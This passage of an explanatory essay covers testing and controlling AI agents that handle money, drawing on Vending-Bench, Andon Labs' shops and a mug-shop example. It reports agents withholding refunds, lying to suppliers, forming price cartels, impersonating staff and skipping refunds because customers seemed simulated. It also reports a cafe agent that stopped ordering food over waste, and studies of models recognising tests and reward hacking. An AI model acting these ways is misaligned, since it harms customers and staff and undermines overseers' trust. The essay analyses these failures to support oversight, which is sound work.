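| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | $80 |

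The retailer can also start from the loss it is willing to accept. To bring the upper bound down to $200 a month, it needs 1,200 correct refunds in a row (3 × 2,000 × $40 ÷ $200).

This calculation assumes that every error costs $40. If all the tests involved $40 refunds, they are poor evidence of what the agent would do when a cafe asks for $1,800.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 15 emails, each sent 20 times. An agent that handles one email correctly will probably handle its copies correctly too, so the owner has closer to 15 independent trials than 300. With 15 trials, the upper bound is about 20%.

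Changing the names and order numbers in the test emails doesn't help much if every email politely describes a chipped mug. The owner would learn more from testing the agent on 300 old complaints picked at random from the shop's mailbox, with the customers' details removed.

### A simulated year of vending machines

Some mistakes appear only after an agent has run a business for months, so a one-minute refund test would miss them. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its bank balance at the end.

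The agent can send and read email, search the internet, check its balance, send money, stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. Software simulates the emails and the customers' purchases. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed in *Vending-Bench*, a talk by Petersson (2026) about the company's experiments. The agent also has to deal with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

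In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The gap between the two Claude models is much smaller than the margin Andon Labs gives for either score, so it is not a reason to prefer either. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

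The score doesn't show how an agent made its money. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and didn't send it. The reasoning that Petersson presented switched several times between paying and not paying, then moved on to the next day's delivery. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

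Withholding a refund increases the final balance, so an owner who judged her test by profit alone might reward the agent for cheating her customers. A refund limit wouldn't prevent this, because it blocks only refunds that the agent tries to make. Her test should therefore include customers who deserve a refund, and she should count each refund the agent withholds from them as an error.

### What real customers added

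Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench, also runs real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and in 2026 it opened a store in San Francisco and a cafe in Stockholm. Anthropic wrote that it ran Project Vend because simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

In the real shops, agents received requests that a programmer would be unlikely to put in a test. An Anthropic employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name its new AI manager "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's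 minimum wage. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

Observer reports that the agent in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, staff pointed out that they would explode. A payment sandbox would have accepted the order, because the amount and the supplier's details could both have been correct.

The cafe's first agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to get a barista to apply it. The cafe lost about $6,000, before fixed costs, in around two months. Petersson says GPT-5.5, which replaced Gemini, seemed harder to manipulate. But he cautions against comparing the two models' profits, because Gemini ran the cafe during the publicity around its opening.

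Andon Labs asked the new agent to justify the cafe's opening hours. It answered that they were the best possible hours because the cafe had no sales at other times, but the cafe was closed at those times. An owner makes the same mistake if she treats a clean test record as evidence about situations she never tested.

Trials with real money are expensive. The San Francisco store's balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612 in less than four months, partly because of rent. Real-money trials are also hard to repeat, since nobody can reopen the same cafe 25 times to measure how often an agent would grant the discount.

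### Whether models recognise tests

In one Vending-Bench run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund for a defective item because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that reasons this way might treat real customers better than pretend ones, in which case the test would make it look worse than it is. But an agent that expects someone to grade its answers might behave better during the test than afterwards. The owner can't simply adjust her results for these effects, because she doesn't know which is larger.

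How often a model recognises a test depends on the test's design. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares traditional tests with simulations based on real conversations. To make a simulation, OpenAI takes a user's conversation with an older model, removes the last answer and has a new model write another. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests.

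The mug shop's sandbox probably resembles the traditional tests. A customer called Test User 3 who pays with card 4242 is an obvious clue that this is a test, and so is a key that starts with "sk_test_". The owner can use realistic names and order histories, and her software can hide the key from the agent.

A more realistic test doesn't always produce different behaviour. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated tester real instructions, tool descriptions and code to build its tests from. This raised the tests' average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' rate of *reward hacking* (satisfying the measure of success without properly doing the task) didn't change significantly. This counts against the idea that models behave well only because a test looks artificial, although even the improved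 tests may have been recognisable as tests. The experiment also covered only programming, and no customer was asking for money.

An agent could also fail to recognise a test and still behave differently in real use. The post *Deployment Awareness* uses the term in its title for a model's recognition that it is in real use. The model could recognise this from details that would be hard to fake, for example a parcel it can track on a courier's website or years of a customer's reviews. If an agent becomes careless only when it is sure that it is in real use, a sandbox that leaves it unsure won't reveal the carelessness.

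### The same model in simulation and in use

OpenAI also checked whether its simulations predicted what models did after release. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and measured 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. Across the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares a simulation of deployment with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. This is good evidence that tests can predict behaviour, at least when they use real conversations.

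Critics can point to the largest error for GPT-5.4, where OpenAI's simulation predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If a simulation predicted that the mug shop's agent would get 1% of refunds wrong, a typical error would put the real rate between about 0.7% and 1.5%, but an error as large as this one would put it at about 21%.

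To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own earlier conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any large difference in behaviour had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that responded differently. These differences in the environment caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

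For the mug shop, this suggests that realistic emails aren't enough if the test tools always answer instantly and correctly. The owner should make the test tools occasionally time out or return an outdated order status, as real ones do.

OpenAI got better results with its employees' coding agents by having another AI model imitate the tools. That model had access to the project's files and a database of earlier tool responses. In a test of whether simulated sessions could be distinguished from real ones, the simulated sessions passed as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real use.

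These comparisons come close to answering the question, but they involve conversations and code. None tested the same agent on the same financial task with test money and then with real money. Project Deal ran its market both for real and in simulation, but used the simulations mainly to compare models.

Andon Labs has tried to combine the advantages of simulation and real operation. Petersson describes copying a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done so far, and continuing it as a simulation. When he asked the agent in a copy of the San Francisco store whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it was running a real store.

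After an AI radio host running on Gemini played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request, the company used this method to test four models, repeating the request 25 times with each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Repeating a suspicious refund request in the same way could show how often an agent would grant it. But even if the agent refused all 25 times, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its rate of granting that particular request at 12%, and the result wouldn't apply to other requests.

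The mug shop's owner can compare the two herself. After the agent has handled 100 real complaints, she can put the same complaints through the sandbox, with the orders as they stood at the time. If the agent refunded 70 of those customers in real life and 90 in the sandbox, her tests make it look more generous than it is. She should run the sandbox version twice, because some decisions may change by chance.

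### Raising the limit in stages

An owner can act without settling the dispute by giving the agent real money gradually. In a *staged release*, the agent moves from test mode to a dry run, then to a small live limit and finally to a larger one, with each stage testing something the previous one couldn't.

Suppose the mug shop gets about 40 refund requests a week, averaging $18. The owner could use these stages:

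| Stage | What the agent may do | What it must achieve to move on | Most it can refund in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test mode | Refund pretend customers | 300 varied complaints with no wrong amounts, duplicates or unpaid refunds | $0 |
| Dry run | Propose decisions on real complaints | 120 complaints, with at most two decisions the owner would reverse | $0 |
| Small live limit | Make five refunds a day of up to $20 each | 150 refunds without an error | $100 |
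| Larger limit | Make refunds of up to $40 each | No further stage; the owner checks 50 refunds a month | $200 |

She should write down these criteria before she starts. Otherwise, after three weeks of work, she may be tempted to excuse a third bad decision in the dry run.

Some of the 300 test complaints should ask for more than the limit allows.

A dry run can miss changes that happen between the simulation and the payment. Ghosh tested a guard that simulated each transaction before signing it. The guard stopped 57.9% of 140 harmful transactions but missed all 50 in which an attacker changed the conditions after the simulation. When Ghosh attached requirements to the payment itself, such as a minimum amount that the wallet had to receive, attackers gained nothing in those 50 cases. If the mug shop's agent previews an order at $640 and the wholesaler then raises the price to $900, a payment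 token with a $700 maximum gives similar protection.

During the small live stage, the owner checks every refund against the customer's email on the same day. Without these checks, she might record no errors only because she hadn't noticed any. At two minutes each, checking 150 refunds takes her five hours over about a month. If she finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 2%, or about $60 a month in wrong refunds at the shop's usual volume.

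If the agent makes one small mistake, the owner can extend the stage to about 235 refunds instead of starting again. With one error in n trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so 235 refunds give the same 2%. If the agent makes a second mistake, it should return to the dry run.

When she raises the maximum to $40, she should check every refund above $20 for the first few weeks, because the previous stage had no refunds that large. The daily limit should be an amount she can afford to lose if her tests are badly wrong, as OpenAI's forecast for the calculator behaviour was.

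However good its record, the agent should go back to test mode immediately after some errors, such as paying the same refund twice, refunding someone who never complained or trying to get around a limit. The owner should disable the agent's refund key, reproduce the problem in the sandbox and fix it before restarting the stages. Three or more poor decisions in the monthly check of 50 refunds are less alarming, but the agent should still return to the dry run.

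A new model also has to start again in test mode, even if its developer calls it an improvement. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but performed worse in the simulated business. Petersson links the lower score to Anthropic removing training meant to develop business skills. Andon Labs reports that the later Fable 5 again used deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped.

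A new model may change some behaviours a lot and others very little. With GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Simulation predicted the new rate better than assuming no change for 8 of those 11, but it was no more accurate than that assumption across all 20. The owner repeats her tests to find changes of that size.

She can reuse the 300 test complaints and the 120 from the dry run, so repeating the first two stages takes days instead of weeks. She should add some recent complaints each time, because she may have adjusted the agent's instructions until it passed the old ones. The new model then starts with the $100 daily limit, even if the old one had reached $200. She should follow the same steps when she adds a tool or makes a major change to the instructions.

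She also has to know when the model has changed. If the company that supplies her agent can replace the model without telling her, she should choose a fixed version or ask for notice. Otherwise, a model she has never tested could start work with a $200 limit based on the previous model's record.

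## Do controls make a business experiment less informative?

A shop owner might raise her agent's limits in stages to avoid losses. Researchers testing whether an agent can run a business alone may want those losses, because they show what the agent can't do yet. In a podcast that Observer quotes, Petersson said Andon Labs wants to automate every part of an organisation. Where that doesn't work, he said, "that is fine", because it shows how far away full automation is.

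On this view, each intervention prevents people from seeing what would have happened without it. In 2025, people at one office with an Andon Labs vending machine copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. According to Andon Labs, nobody placed an order, because a person still had to make the final purchase. This control saved money, but nobody knows whether the agent would have noticed the problem when it had to pay full price for a MacBook.

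A control can cause the behaviour that researchers observe. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and once they didn't respond for some time while customers waited. The agent acting as chief executive began writing about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. An agent that could issue refunds itself might not have done this.

Supporters of controls reply that an experiment without them can cost more than planned, harm people who never agreed to take part, and produce a result that nobody can interpret. Two of Andon Labs' businesses, a shop and a café, are useful for comparing these views because they had some controls but not others.

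### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month. It gave the agent Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to run the shop at a profit. Luna hired contractors, chose the stock and recruited two full-time employees. The shop opened in April 2026, and Backlund, the company's other founder, told Observer he hoped to keep Luna running for all three years.

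People kept quite a few decisions in Andon Labs' businesses, although Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers". The Ukrainian site BZH, citing Bloomberg, reports that Andon Labs obtained the permits and handles personnel matters. If Luna cancels a shift, people arrange the employee's pay. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages, so the staff are paid even if the shop has a bad week.

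News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a monitoring system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in over Slack. They have done so several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

Luna made several mistakes, some of them expensive. It ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it also approved every request for time off, including some that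 left nobody to open the shop.

Soon after the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna later estimated that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000.

The founders were right to doubt the forecast. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited in September and found the balance down to $60,000. LobsterBlog, citing TIME, gives $61,186 after five months. Entrepreneur probably confused the money left with the money lost when it wrote that Luna was "down $62,000". The sources disagree on how revenue compared with the cost of the AI. According to etailment, the shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for running Luna, but SFGate's reporter wrote that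 revenue was far below the cost of the AI.

The experiment could cost Andon Labs more than Luna's $100,000 budget. Rent over the 36-month lease is $270,000, at $7,500 a month. If Luna had spent its whole budget on rent, Andon Labs would still have owed $170,000. Three years of AI use, at about $4,000 a month, would add about $144,000. The company might reduce these costs by finding another tenant or a cheaper model.

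Even the balance probably leaves out part of the cost. If Luna started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $61,186 left, it spent about $58,800. Five months' rent was $37,500, which leaves about $21,300 for wages, stock, decorating and everything else. But two people working 40 hours a week at $22 an hour, the lowest wage that Spider's Web reports, would earn about $38,000 in five months. Either the staff worked far fewer hours or some of their wages came from another account.

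### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café in mid-April 2026, with an agent called Mona in charge and a budget of about $21,000. The company signed the lease, which required a $13,000 deposit, and legally employs the two baristas. Its team steps in if things go badly, according to HK01's *AI當咖啡店老闆狂虧本 因「健忘」重複下單 兩萬資金燒剩五千*.

The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). But by 12 May it had spent more than $16,000 of its budget (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context window. The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they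 called the "Hall of Shame", according to the company's account (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The budget didn't cap the loss here either. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reports that Mona spent about $38,000 against $9,000 in revenue while it ran on Gemini. That $29,000 loss is $8,000 more than the starting budget, so Andon Labs presumably added money or paid some of the bills. GPT-5.5, which replaced Gemini, monitored costs more closely.

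Mona then became too careful. Over the summer it noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and it stopped ordering any pastries or fresh food. In November the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball, and families and office workers were walking out, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's AI costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

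This is a good argument for letting an agent fail. If someone at Andon Labs had told Mona in July to order cinnamon buns, the café would probably have sold more, but nobody would have learned that the agent could leave a café without food for months. The loss fell mainly on Andon Labs, which had chosen to run the experiment, and customers could go to another café.

Earlier help did hide some of Mona's failures. According to ynet, when Mona missed the bakery's ordering deadline, the baristas had to buy pastries at a supermarket. Sales of those pastries still added to the café's revenue. To judge Mona's performance, a researcher would have to know which sales depended on the baristas' shopping.

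### Why Andon Labs runs and monitors these businesses

Andon Labs' founders expect AI-run businesses to arrive whether or not they build any. They say they would rather be the first to run them, while "monitoring every interaction" and measuring how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have. They also want to use what they learn to improve tests of AI systems. Hanna Petersson said another reason for the café was to find out what ethical questions come up when an AI employs people.

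Andon Labs's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator argues against relying on people for safety: "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Yet in its August 2025 safety report, the company planned to keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand manipulation. The two positions can be consistent if human approval is temporary while the company develops better controls. According to Entrepreneur, Petersson also told the New York Times that the shop is proof that businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

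Monitoring doesn't have the drawback critics see in other controls. For its vending machines, Andon Labs had other AI models look for obvious misbehaviour as it happened, and periodically had a model analyse the agents' full history. Reading a log doesn't change an order the agent has already placed, so even someone who wants the agent to fail can accept a complete log.

An agent might behave better if it knows that someone is watching. Andon Labs partly addresses this by giving its agents a place for notes and telling them that nobody else can read the notes, although staff and oversight models do. This may make the notes more candid, but only while the agents believe the notes are private.

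Some critics doubt that the shop is a serious experiment. Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that it has no clear purpose beyond marketing the company. SFGate's reporter complained that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions and that nobody had set up the experiment to produce proper results.

The reporter has a point, but removing the human checks wouldn't fix the experiment's design. Andon Labs has only one such shop and no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened and on Claude Fable 5 in July. If sales had doubled that month, nobody could have told whether the new model, the season or a newspaper article was responsible.

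### What controls add to an experiment

A known maximum loss lets more people run experiments. Andon Labs can absorb a $40,000 loss in five months, but most small shops can't. Limiting losses can also make a trial last longer. If an agent ends the trial on the second day by spending $2,000 on one terrible order, the researchers have only two days of evidence. With a limit of $150 per order, they can see whether the agent repeats the mistake or learns from it.

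But the maximum holds only if it includes the rent, wages and AI bill as well as the agent's own spending. An operator who wants a firm maximum should add these up before choosing the agent's budget, and avoid contracts that last longer than the trial.

Controls can also protect people who didn't choose the risk. PYMNTS reported that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and impersonated two Andon Labs employees in emails to city regulators. One of its emergency orders arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than the pay of the man it hired, according to Success magazine, and posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. A researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked in HK01 whether anyone cares if customers get food poisoning or hiring is biased, or whether people will simply let the agent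 decide.

Guaranteed wages protected the staff from losing pay when Luna cancelled a shift, but not from a lower rate or a published salary. A spending limit wouldn't have prevented those harms either, so a person should review pay offers and any message to an official.

Reviewing an agent's emails before they are sent protects outsiders, and researchers usually lose little information by doing it. In 2025 a customer who pretended to have $1 million asked one of the vending machine agents to find new algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, and a reviewer stopped it. The draft had already shown the agent's poor judgement, and nobody at the university had to answer it. The researchers lost only the chance to see what the agent would have done with a reply.

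An experiment also needs a rule for when it ends, because otherwise an operator can stop just after a good week and report a success. Andon Market may run for the length of its lease, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that it wasn't clear how long the café would continue.

Suppose an AI agent runs a shop that is equally likely to gain or lose $100 each week. After four weeks, the shop has a 5 in 16 chance (31%) of being ahead. But if the owner can end the experiment at any point in those four weeks when the shop is ahead, her chance of reporting a profit doubles to 10 in 16 (62.5%), although the agent is no better at running the shop. She can avoid this by choosing the end date in advance. She can still stop early because of a large loss or harm to someone, as long as she wrote down those conditions beforehand too.

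The remaining argument is about the record of human help. In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, adds that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Andon Labs' staff prompted Luna to search for its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. LobsterBlog, citing TIME, reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and turned to dismissal only after a manager asked a leading question. People at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

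A useful record would therefore list the warning as Luna's own proposal, the manager's question as an intervention, and the dismissal as the result of both. Counting the dismissal as Luna's decision alone would be misleading. Andon Labs later replayed the situation with seven AI models. A replay without the manager's question could show what Luna would have done if the manager had not asked it.

Help from shop staff is harder to record because much of it is common sense. Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, told IEEE Spectrum it was "almost like I'm running the store". According to Slashdot's excerpt, he sometimes ignores Luna's request to check something in the back to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. If he then sells a candle to a customer who would otherwise have found nobody there, the sale counts as Luna's in the accounts. Staff could keep a short daily list of instructions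 they ignored or corrected.

### What a limit hides

The objection to controls is partly correct, because when a spending limit blocks an order, the researchers can't observe what would have followed. They know the agent would have spent at least the amount of that order, but not whether the goods would have sold or whether it would have ordered more the next day.

They can, however, report how often the agent reached a limit, what the limit declined and every human intervention. Suppose two agents each run a shop for a month and lose $150:

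| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $150 | $150 |
| Times it reached a limit | 0 | 14 |
| Value of the orders declined | $0 | $2,300 |
| Human interventions | 1 | 9 |

The loss alone suggests that the agents did equally well. The other three rows show that agent A ran its shop mostly without help, while agent B's result depended heavily on the limits and on people. Because of the limits, the experiment doesn't show what agent B's orders would have led to, but reporting the limits keeps readers from overestimating how independent agent B was.

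The researchers should describe each declined order and count repeated attempts separately. If agent B asked for the same $500 order four times, it was trying to spend $500, not $2,000. The repeated attempts are also worth reporting because they suggest that the agent didn't understand the refusal or was trying to get around it.

A limit can also affect an agent that never reaches it. An agent that knows about a $150 limit may not request a $400 order, and the log will then have no record of it. The report on the experiment should therefore state what the agent knew about its limits. If the researchers don't tell the agent about them, they will see more of what it would try to buy, but also more declined payments, which may annoy suppliers.

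A fixed limit is easier to interpret than a person's advice. A $150 limit treats every $200 order alike, and another researcher can repeat the experiment with the same limit. A manager may ask "Are you sure?" only when she disapproves, and her tone may reveal the answer she wants. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents about profit helped keep them on track, but they made no meaningful profit even with regular help. Those results don't show how much worse the agents would have done without it.

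How much a control hides also depends on what the experiment is testing. A minimum price set above cost would spoil a test of whether the agent can price goods, because the software would correct the mistakes the researchers want to count, but it would do little harm to a test of whether the agent can find reliable suppliers. To study pricing, researchers could let the agent set any price and have it sell cheap goods in small quantities, so that they could afford the loss even if it gave everything away.

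### A four-week trial with $2,000

Suppose the mug shop's owner wants to know whether an agent can run an online shop by itself. She opens a separate shop for tea towels and lets the agent choose the stock, prices and advertising from 1 to 28 February 2027. She packs the parcels, and customers pay the postage. She divides $2,000 into four budgets:

| Budget | Credential | Limit | Approval rule | What the log measures | When this activity stops |
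|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, $1,000 | A card that works only at three wholesalers | $150 an order and $400 a week | Any new wholesaler | Sales of each product compared with its cost | More than $600 of stock is unsold after two weeks |
| Advertising, $600 | Access to one Google campaign through software that can't change its budget | A daily budget of $19 | Each new advert, but only to check for false claims | Advertising cost per sale | The agent spends $150 without a sale |
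| Refunds, $300 | A restricted key for this shop's payments | $30 each and $60 a day | A second refund to the same customer | Refunds paid, and refunds the agent wrongly refused | One duplicate refund, or one to someone who never complained |
| Subscriptions, $100 | A card for one approved seller, which expires on 28 February | $40 a plan, counting its full minimum term | Every plan, to check its minimum term and how to cancel | Whether the agent used what it bought | The agent signs up for a plan without approval |

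For all four budgets, the log also records every declined request and every intervention.

With a daily budget of $19, Google can charge at most $577.60 for advertising in a month. Only one monthly limit applies if the whole trial runs in February. Google may spend up to $38 in a day, so the agent could have spent $150 by the fourth day without making a sale. The owner would then pause the campaign and let the rest of the trial continue.

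Her approval rules are deliberately narrow. If the agent wants to use a new wholesaler, she checks that the company exists and that the order doesn't commit the shop to further purchases. She doesn't reject products, such as tea towels, just because she finds them ugly. Choosing stock is part of what she wants to test, and the $150 limit already caps the loss from a poor choice.

Refunds need different treatment because the customers never agreed to take part. If the agent uses up the $300, or wrongly refuses a customer, the owner pays the refund herself and records it as an intervention. She keeps the shop's revenue in an account the agent can't use, so there is money for these refunds. This also prevents the agent from spending more than $2,000 by reinvesting that revenue, though it makes the trial a little less like a real business.

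She puts another $150 into a prepaid account for the AI model, and the model stops working when the money runs out. That brings the most she plans to risk to $2,150, plus her own time. The trial ends early if the agent impersonates a person, as Mona did, or tries to get around a limit after the software has declined a request. Asking again doesn't count, because the agent may only have misunderstood the refusal.

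Suppose the trial runs to its end date and produces this result:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $1,020 |
| Stock | −$820 |
| Advertising | −$540 |
| Refunds | −$90 |
| Subscriptions | −$58 |
| AI model | −$120 |
| **Loss, treating unsold stock as worthless** | **−$608** |

The log also shows that the software declined one $380 order five times. The owner rejected two $120 orders from new wholesalers because both wanted a commitment to monthly purchases. She intervened twice more, once to pay a $24 refund that the agent had wrongly refused (included in the $90) and once to answer its question about postage.

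The blocked orders total $620. If those goods had sold for twice what they cost, the $608 loss would have become a $12 profit. If none had sold, the loss would have been $1,228. These figures are rough, because the agent might have made different decisions after a good or bad order, and they leave out what the two monthly commitments would have cost later. But they show how uncertain the $608 figure is. The owner wouldn't need this range if she and the software had declined nothing.

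The controls did make this trial less informative about profit, mostly because of the $150 order limit, which accounts for $380 of the $620. In a second trial, the owner could raise that limit to $400 and keep the $1,000 total, which would let the agent place the large order without increasing her maximum loss. She has no reason to drop the rule about new wholesalers, since it kept the shop out of two contracts that would have outlasted the trial.
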